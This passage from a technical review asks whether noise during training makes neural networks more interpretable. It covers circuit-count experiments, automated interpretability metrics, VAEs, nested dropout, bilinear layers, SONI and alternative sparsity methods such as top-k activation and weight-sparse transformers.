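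One of their two searches began with circuits, which are parts of the network that connect inputs to outputs. A circuit is perfect if, on its own, it gives the same answers as the whole network. An interpretation then assigns each neuron in the circuit a logic gate consistent with that neuron's activations.

A single neuron can fit more than one logic gate. If a neuron computes a + b for inputs of 0 or 1, its possible activations are 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if activations of 1 and above count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. A neuron can also fit two gates that differ only on inputs that never occur. If two neurons are never on together, a later neuron that computes their OR also computes their XOR.

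The other search started with an algorithm (a logical formula for the target gate) and looked for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. A mapping matches each step to one or more neurons, and it is perfect if copying those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another always changes the output as the formula predicts.

Both searches usually found many explanations. One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. It also had 159 perfect mappings for just two formulas.

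Méloux and colleagues then repeated the experiment, adding Gaussian noise at a level of 0.1 to the training inputs. The table shows averages per network.

| Count | Without noise | With noise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 | < 0.001 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 | < 0.001 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 | < 0.001 |
| Algorithms | 2.70 | 2.56 | 0.77 |
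| Mappings per algorithm | 2.84 | 3.05 | 0.62 |
| Total mappings | 9.86 | 9.89 | 0.96 |

Noise almost halved the number of circuits, leaving fewer candidates for which part of the network performs the task. But each circuit had about seven times as many interpretations, so there were 2.7 times as many candidates overall for which part performs the task and what it computes. When the search started from algorithms instead of circuits, noise made no detectable difference.

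The averages in the table do not multiply to the average total. With noise, 28.6 × 16,400 is about 469,000, well above the average total of 285,000, because networks with fewer circuits tended to have more interpretations per circuit.

The increase may have occurred because noise made the smaller circuits fail. The number of interpretations grows exponentially with the size of a circuit, so the larger circuits that remained would have more of them. The circuit count may also have been distorted, because Méloux and colleagues kept the search manageable by counting only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. If noise made the working circuits larger, some may have fallen outside the search. Comparing circuit sizes with and without noise would test this explanation.

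The experiment is evidence against the idea that input noise generally makes explanations more nearly unique. It does not directly test whether readable neurons do so, because Méloux and colleagues did not measure whether the noisy networks had sparser or more monosemantic neurons. They also used only one noise level. The paper's main text describes the basic networks used for comparison as trained with noise, but the appendix that reports these results describes them as trained without it.

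The raw counts may exaggerate how confusing the networks are, since some interpretations differ only in cases that never occur. Still, none of the networks in an experiment on network size had exactly one interpretation. The median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

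Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network's behaviour may be satisfied with any explanation that reliably makes this possible. Noise would then make the network more transparent only if it made explanations more useful or easier to understand, which the counts do not measure.

### Do monosemantic features cost performance?

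Readable features do not necessarily make a network less accurate. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features from a ResNet-18 with two more monosemantic kinds. One came from a version of the network trained to produce only non-negative features, which makes them sparse. The other came from a sparse autoencoder added to the ordinary network after training. They then replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones and trained a linear classifier on each set of features. The table shows test accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

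| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Non-negative features | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

With correct labels, the monosemantic features were about as good as the ordinary ones or slightly worse. On CIFAR-100, non-negative features lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Monosemantic features were clearly better on both datasets when many labels were wrong, and they were also more robust to noise in the test images. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on only 10% of the ImageNet-100 training images, keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points.

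Zhang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic features are further apart, so a classifier is less likely to fit label errors. But a non-negativity constraint or a sparse autoencoder could reduce overfitting in other ways, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of monosemanticity. Abedsoltan and colleagues found a different advantage in their experiments, where networks with specialised neurons needed less data, as the number of clusters grew, than a method that learns one shared set of important directions for all inputs.

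Neither result shows how much performance a network loses when noise is used to obtain such features. The loss varies widely. Moderate early noise did not harm the small GPT-2 model, but even weak noise on the pixels seriously reduced AlexNet's accuracy. Whether a loss is acceptable depends on what the network is for. If developers find it unacceptable and deploy the ordinary network instead, a clear explanation of the noisy network may not apply to the one in use.

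### Measuring whether neurons are easier to read

Testing the argument in language models requires a measure of readability that works on thousands of units. A common method is automated interpretability, in which a language model generates a description of what a unit responds to, based on text that activates it. A model then uses the description to predict which words activate the unit, and the accuracy of its predictions is the score.

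Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to units from sparse autoencoders. They compared Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to versions of the same models with random weights. The random versions scored lower in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones, and in many settings the scores were similar. When, as a control, they gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

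The random transformers contained simple features that scored well because they were easy to describe. Many responded to a single word or word fragment. The trained and random models did differ in how widely each unit's activity spread over different tokens, with units in the later layers of trained models responding to a wider range. Noise could therefore raise the average score by replacing abstract features with simple ones. Heap and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, so the problem could be larger or smaller for a network's own neurons.

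In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe similar failures in several other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the large number of tests, it found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. For noise training, one such alternative would be a network without injected noise that performs equally well.

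Measures of polysemanticity can also overstate it. A neuron that fires for both the financial and the river sense of "bank" may simply detect the word, even though it seems to have two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. It used 407 words with several senses and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, sharing a word produced more similar neuron activity than sharing a meaning.

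Standard scores therefore overstate polysemanticity, but it is unclear by how much. Among neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the same neuron shared a word, a figure that covers only words with several senses. A cautious correction reclassified about 10% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2. Noise that changed how strongly a model relied on exact words could change its score even if its neurons still represented the same concepts.

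### How much is left to gain?

The case for using noise is stronger if neurons are not already readable, and in 2023 many researchers thought they were not. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding" and gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view was mostly mistaken. Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many responses that looked unrelated seemed to be extensions of an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected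 the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included, and the specialised neuron above shows how much the second choice can matter. The essay also reports that changing the architecture of InceptionV1, while keeping its size and training data the same, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. If so, a better architecture can provide the transparency that supporters of noise hope to get from noise.

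A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could be used to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had one dominant role, but some were polysemantic.

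*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John". It could still count as polysemantic by the usual definition, which is based on what a neuron responds to, because the two inputs have little in common.

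Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives over many positions in text to estimate which concepts an internal signal represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average, and propose an improved version. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

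These findings are recent, and other researchers dispute how far they extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger, but the number rose. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. inneratom-ai did not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

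testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Neurons that are readable on ordinary text may not be readable there. There is also contrary evidence from an older image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on the principal components of the activations were more complete and easier to understand than explanations based on neurons.

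If Cammarata's estimate is roughly right, noise could make at most about a tenth of the poles in such a language model more monosemantic. Superposition may also occur mostly outside the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that it occurs in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

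Noise might still help by reducing the number of neurons a person has to examine. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, 286,000 per token would be far too many to read. Moderate noise left far fewer neurons active in the small GPT-2 model, but nobody has shown that this works in a large language model. Noise that favours copies, such as dropout, could have the opposite effect.

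## Methods that use noise to make networks easier to read

A few methods, the best understood of which came about by accident, use noise that pushes features onto particular units or directions. Similarly, Aladrah and colleagues designed a parametrisation that steers noisy training towards weights of −1 and +1.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each input into a few latent units and reconstructs the input from them. The encoder computes a mean μⱼ and a noise level σⱼ for every latent unit, and the decoder receives

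zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ

where each εⱼ is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the penalty

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

A unit with μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1 on every input has no penalty, but it carries no information about the input. The penalty grows without limit as σⱼ approaches zero, so training can't remove the noise entirely. Training lowers σⱼ only where the better reconstruction outweighs the added penalty.

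In trained VAEs, single latent units often match recognisable properties, such as the direction a face is looking. This was puzzling, because the ideal objective behind VAEs stays the same when the latent space rotates. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to the independent noise on each unit. Their example is a linear decoder with two latent units and three outputs:

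(z₁, z₂) → (4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂, 5z₁ − z₂)

Noise on the two units adds 50σ₁² + 3σ₂² to the average squared error, since 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. When the noise levels are small, the penalty depends almost entirely on their logarithms, so holding the penalty fixed means holding the product σ₁σ₂ fixed. The table shows the added error with this product set to 1 for simplicity.

| Noise levels | Original axes | Axes rotated by 45 degrees |
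|---|---|---|
| Equal on both units | 53 | 53 |
| Best choice for these axes | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Equal noise on both units adds the same error at every rotation angle, as it does in any linear layer. But a VAE can give the units different amounts of noise. Before the rotation, it can put most of the noise on z₂, which hardly affects the output. After the rotation, both units affect the output strongly, so moving noise from one to the other barely reduces the error.

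The added error is lowest when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are perpendicular. In the example, turning the original axes by about 5 degrees makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the error to 23.2. Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of this result for nonlinear decoders, assuming that each latent unit is either precise or unused. Their VAEs stayed close to that condition for at least 90% of training.

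Like principal component analysis (PCA), this mechanism sorts directions by how strongly they affect the output, not by what they mean. If two features affect the output equally and in perpendicular directions, every rotation of the two gives the same error, so the noise does not separate them.

In the most informative test, Rolínek and colleagues kept the noise but removed its alignment with the axes. They let the encoder choose correlated noise, which makes the loss the same for every rotation. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with known positions, sizes and orientations, they scored from 0 to 1 how well single units matched these properties. A VAE with extra weight on the penalty scored 0.33 with independent noise and 0.12 with correlated noise, while a plain autoencoder scored 0.09. Scores varied a lot between runs, and 0.33 is far from a perfect match, but the comparison shows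 that the shape of the noise matters, not just its presence.

Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, applied a similar idea to classifiers. Their method multiplies activations by random factors, and the network sets the noise level for each example. A penalty compares the noisy activations with a distribution in which all the units are independent. They proved that this also penalises total correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the units are independent. However, like low correlation between neurons, independence does not guarantee that features line up with units.

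### Nested dropout

Nested dropout gives the units an order as well as fixed axes. At each training step, the method draws a random cut-off b and sets every hidden unit after the b-th to zero, so unit 5 is kept only when units 1 to 4 are kept too. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams drew the cut-off from a geometric distribution in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014), so unit j is kept with probability ρʲ⁻¹. With ρ = 0.9, unit 1 is always kept, unit 10 is kept 39% of the time, and unit 50 is kept 0.6% of the time.

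Suppose the data vary along two directions with variances 4 and 1, and a linear autoencoder has two hidden units with perpendicular weights of length 1. With both units present, the reconstruction is perfect however the units divide the two directions between them. Now suppose nested dropout removes the second unit half the time. The average error is then 0.5 if unit 1 encodes the stronger direction, 2 if it encodes the weaker one, and 1.25 if both units respond equally to both directions. Nested dropout therefore favours encoding the stronger direction in unit 1, whereas in ordinary training the error is the same for every arrangement.

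Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout does not reduce reconstruction quality for autoencoders with a linear decoder, since every optimal solution under nested dropout is also optimal without it. If the weight vectors must also be perpendicular and of length 1, the solution is exactly PCA, with the strongest component first. The proofs require only that every cut-off has some chance of occurring.

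A person reading such a network knows which unit matters most for reconstruction, but not what it represents. Balestriero and LeCun found that the directions with the most variance are often not the most useful for recognising objects. Rippel and colleagues mainly used the ordered codes for compression and fast search. Searching a database of a million entries took about 200 microseconds, which was roughly 15,000 times faster than checking every entry.

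The cut-off distribution is also hard to choose because units late in the order rarely take part in training. *Variational Nested Dropout* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2021) made the distribution trainable.

#### The same nesting in sparse autoencoders

Nesting can reduce a problem with sparse autoencoders, which split a trained model's activations into many features. Suppose one unit responds to female names and another responds only to "Lily". Using both for "Lily" takes two active units, so training for sparsity favors a solution in which the general unit stops firing on "Lily" and the specific unit represents both that the name is female and that it is "Lily". A person who reads the general unit as a detector of female names would then wrongly expect it to fire on "Lily".

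Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found this gap when they increased an autoencoder from 300 to 1,000 units on a small language model trained on children's stories. To address it, they require the first m units to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, for several values of m at once. The early units then have to cover general concepts such as female names, including "Lily".

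In a toy model with a known hierarchy of features, an ordinary sparse autoencoder turned off the general unit whenever a specific one fired, while the nested version kept it active. Nesting reduced this problem in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, but it also made reconstruction slightly worse.

Nesting may not need noise. Bussmann and colleagues tried both random cut-offs and a fixed set, with the loss summing the error at each cut-off. Nested dropout's average loss is also a weighted sum over cut-offs, so the fixed version has the same kind of explicit regulariser without the randomness. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels. A sparse autoencoder also only describes the model's activations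 and does not make the model itself easier to read.

### Bilinear layers trained with input noise

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). It resembles the ReGLU and SwiGLU layers described earlier, but neither function passes through a ReLU or similar curve. Any weighted sum of its outputs therefore has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Splitting Q into perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ gives

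xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

For example, the product x₁x₂ has two eigenvectors, one for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. In an image classifier, each eigenvector is a picture of a pattern that counts for or against a class. A person can read these pictures from the weights without running the network on any data.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used noise to make classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing easier to read. Without regularisation, the digit eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding Gaussian noise to the input removed much of this concentration, and stronger noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

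The formula suggests a reason. For Gaussian input noise of any size, the variance of xᵀQx is exactly

4σ²‖Qx‖² + 2σ⁴ Σᵢ λᵢ²

The left-hand term is the usual penalty on the input gradient, which is 2Qx here. It is zero for an eigenvector that responds only to pixels that are blank in every training image. The right-hand term still penalises that eigenvector, because the noise puts values on the blank pixels. When the noise is weak, the factor σ⁴ makes this penalty very small, so removing such eigenvectors may take fairly strong noise.

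The evidence that noise made the features easier to read is mostly visual, though Pearce and colleagues also estimated how many pixels the leading eigenvectors used, and noise reduced that number considerably. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear layers, describes the improvement from noisy training and weight decay as qualitative.

A further experiment showed that the stray pixels mattered to the network. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors of the unregularised classifier to design a pattern that changed only pixels near the edge, all of them active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding this pattern caused more errors than adding the same values in random positions. The eigenvectors therefore revealed a real weakness, which makes it more plausible that their cleaner appearance after noisy training reflects a real change in the network.

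Other kinds of noise worked less well. Salt-and-pepper noise gave lower accuracy and less readable features. Perlin noise, which varies smoothly across the image, did worst and left the overfitting in place. Smooth noise changes neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, so it does little to penalise weights that respond to the difference between them. Dropout and Gaussian noise on the activations had no noticeable effect, which Pearce and colleagues think may be because the networks were shallow.

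The paper contradicts itself on whether noise leaves fewer eigenvectors to examine. The main text says that noise lowers the rank, but measurements in an appendix show that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay reduces it. The appendix result fits the formula better. A penalty on squared eigenvalues is lower for two eigenvalues of 1 than for a single eigenvalue of 2, so it does not tend to concentrate the computation in a few eigenvectors.

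Pearce and colleagues also analyzed bilinear layers in language models with 33 to 335 million parameters. In one model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". The listed training settings for these models include weight decay but no input noise, so the result is evidence that bilinear layers make networks easier to read, but not that noise does.

### Selective orthogonalisation via noise injection

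Selective orthogonalisation via noise injection (SONI) tries to free one chosen feature from superposition and leave most of the network as it is. If a feature represents dangerous knowledge, for example, a developer may want to remove it without disturbing unrelated features that overlap with it. The method works on the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which computes hidden activations h = Wx and uses the same weights to read the outputs from them. It has three steps:

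1. Train the autoencoder normally until its features share dimensions.
2. Choose a target feature that overlaps strongly with others, and let t be its direction, scaled to length 1.
3. Fine-tune the autoencoder while replacing h with h + a(c)εt, where ε is a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ.

Here c is the cosine of the angle between h and the target t. The function a(c) is zero when h is perpendicular to t or points exactly along it. It rises linearly on either side of the perpendicular, reaching its maximum when h points almost along t or directly opposite it.

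When a partly overlapping feature is active, the noise disturbs the target's output and, through the overlap, the feature's own output. Turning the feature away from the target reduces both errors. The same weights also read the noisy activation, and the noise penalises any component they have along t. Removing that component can shorten a feature as well as turn it. The developers calculated that the noise can only rotate features, because the cosine does not depend on the length of h, but their calculation leaves out this penalty.

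The smallest experiment had five features in two dimensions, which formed a pentagon after ordinary training. After fine-tuning, two of the five had collapsed to almost nothing, and the target was perpendicular to the other two. This collapse is hard to avoid because a plane has only two directions perpendicular to the target, so a third feature perpendicular to it would have to share a direction with one of the others. The average error rose only slightly, but that can happen even when a whole feature is lost, if features are rare and the loss function gives some of them little weight.

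SONI also worked in toy models with 20, 400 and 1,600 features, where the largest overlap with the target feature fell close to zero. Features in larger spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular from the start, so SONI had less overlap to remove there. The overlap stayed low across a range of noise levels, but as the noise increased, the error rose steadily and the target feature shrank. The developers therefore recommend using the weakest noise that removes the overlap.

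The method fails once more than about one feature is active per input on average. Suppose the target and a perpendicular feature are both active at strength 1. Their sum lies at 45 degrees to the target, so c is 0.71 and the activation receives strong noise, even though both features already have ideal directions. If there are many independent features and an average of one is active per input, at least one other feature is active in about 63% of the inputs where the target appears. With an average of two, this rises to 86%. In these denser conditions, the target collapsed and its overlap with other features grew.

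Nobody has reported a test of SONI on a language model. The method failed when many features were active at once, and a sentence usually involves many features. The developers did not test whether separating the target makes it easier to remove or amplify. Even if the method worked completely, it would make one direction cleaner but would not make individual neurons easier to read. The developers chose noise partly to avoid changing the loss function. A direct penalty on c would need the same information, so it would be a useful comparison.

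### Reaching the same end without noise

An L1 penalty discourages activity directly. In Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, it produced sparse neurons and some of the same filters that training with noise did. Other methods build the constraint into the architecture or the starting weights.

#### Top-k activation

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on short children's stories. In the main model, each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on their values for each token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and then used them to predict which new passages would activate each neuron, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

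| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Dense, with the same loss | 60.5% |
| Dense, with the same number of neurons | 66.7% |
| Eight active neurons per layer | 86.6% |

Heap and colleagues found that automated descriptions can score well even for random networks, so the comparison with trained models matters more here than the score. Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small groups of neurons that could reproduce a prediction on their own, and found them for 14 of 15 prompts. The median group size was 12 neurons.

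The sparse model needed eight times as many feed-forward neurons as the dense model with the same loss. About 3.5% of its neurons were dead, despite a procedure that reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps. Doubling the width again raised this share to 22.9%.

#### Wider layers and negative biases

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 sparse features from 64 numbers that mixed them. Layers with more neurons had more monosemantic ones but also needed more computation. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two.

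Starting the biases near −1 made this outcome much more reliable. At first no neuron fired and the network could not learn, so a small weight decay moved the biases back towards zero until neurons began to activate. Jermyn and colleagues then switched the decay off for the second half of training. This worked about as well as penalizing activity directly. Unlike strong input noise, this method makes the biases negative without raising the loss or damaging the input.

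Even the best networks trained with this method still had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, and on a harder task the negative biases worked only with a high learning rate or less weight decay.

#### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections between neurons instead of the number of active neurons. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

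The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform it. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss. The circuit for closing strings had nine connections. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task, which confirms that the model relied on it.

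Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether short rules could explain single weights. A language model wrote a rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers checked the rule on new text by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. Only about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a reliable rule, but the shares in two dense models were even lower, at 1.5% and 0.4%.

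Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also report that many neurons are dead, some are still polysemantic, and the models are hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

#### Topographic training

Topographic training arranges a layer's units on a grid and penalises differences between the weights of neighbours. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) tested this on a 12-layer vision transformer trained on 100 classes of photographs. For each class, the researchers took the 16 units it activated most and copied their activations into the network while it processed an image of another class. In the network trained without the penalty, this changed the output 1.68 times as much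 as copying 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.79.

The units' selectivity for single classes hardly changed, at 0.236 compared with 0.234 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. A person would have fewer units to examine for each class, but each unit would be just as mixed as before. The 16 units were also only 6% closer together on the grid, on average, than in the ordinary network. Ranka and colleagues note that a selectivity score based on image classes could miss units that specialise in textures or parts of objects.

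#### Comparing the methods

| Method | Largest setting tested | Main evidence of readability | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent VAE noise | Small image autoencoders | Units match known properties better than with correlated noise | Match is still weak |
| Input noise with bilinear layers | Digit and clothing classifiers | Cleaner pictures that use fewer pixels | More eigenvectors to examine |
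| SONI | Toy models with 1,600 features | Little overlap with one chosen feature | Fails when features often occur together |
| Top-k activation | Five-layer language model | Better descriptions and small circuits | Eight times as many feed-forward neurons |
| Negative biases and wider layers | Toy models with 512 features | Nearly every feature has its own neuron | Extra computation for width |
| Weight sparsity | Language models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
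| Topographic penalty | 12-layer vision transformer | More influential groups of units | Units no more selective |

Noise has the clear advantage of adding little computation to each training step, since it only requires drawing random numbers. But the evidence for readable language models comes from models trained with direct limits on activations and weights. Nobody has tested the noise-trained GPT-2 models in the same way, although applying Korznikov and colleagues' test to them would take fairly little computation.

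### Choosing a noise

The best place to add noise depends on which part of the network one wants to read. Input noise suits first-layer filters, input gradients and the eigenvectors of bilinear layers. Noise makes a particular hidden layer's neurons sparser only if it enters before the ReLU. Weight noise is better for lowering a layer's rank than for aligning features with neurons. The AlexNet results show that these methods need particular care in convolutional networks.

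The effect of noise depends on its size relative to the signal. If a neuron's incoming weights have length 2 and the input noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise in its pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.6. This noise will often push the neuron across its threshold if its pre-activations are usually around 0.5. If they are around 10, it will almost never do so, and will act only as a penalty on the neuron's gradient. It makes sense to try several noise levels and keep the weakest one that has the desired effect.

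The shape of the noise determines which arrangement of features it favours. In a linear layer, equal Gaussian noise does not favour particular axes, but independent noise with adjustable levels can. Nested dropout does too, and it also ranks the units. Ordinary dropout favours copies of features, so it is a poor choice for someone who wants fewer neurons to examine. The failure of Perlin noise suggests that correlations in the noise matter too.

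Reducing the noise gradually and then training further without it is safer than stopping it abruptly. Methods without noise use similar schedules. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and introduce weight sparsity over the first half of training, and Jermyn and colleagues finish training without the weight decay that made their dead neurons active.

Neurons that rarely fire are easily mistaken for dead ones. A neuron that fires on one input in 100,000 has a 90% chance of staying silent on a test set of 10,000, so counting dead neurons requires a large sample. The count also needs to be repeated after the noise has gone and late in training, because neurons can die long after the loss has levelled off, as they did in one of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders. Larger batches can reduce the number of dead neurons, and so can resetting them. Gao and colleagues forced neurons to stay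 alive by requiring each to keep at least four nonzero weights, but they suspect that this preserved some irrelevant neurons and made their models look less monosemantic.

When noise is added inside the network, the ratio of typical activation size to σ should stay roughly stable during training. If the ratio keeps rising, the network may be enlarging its activations instead of changing its features, and normalisation or multiplicative noise is a better choice.

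A fair test also needs comparison networks trained without noise, ideally one that matches the noise-trained network's loss and one that matches its number of neurons, as in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. A third could match its sparsity through top-k activation or an L1 penalty. If the third network's neurons are just as readable as the noise-trained network's, the benefit comes from sparsity, which noise is only one way to produce.
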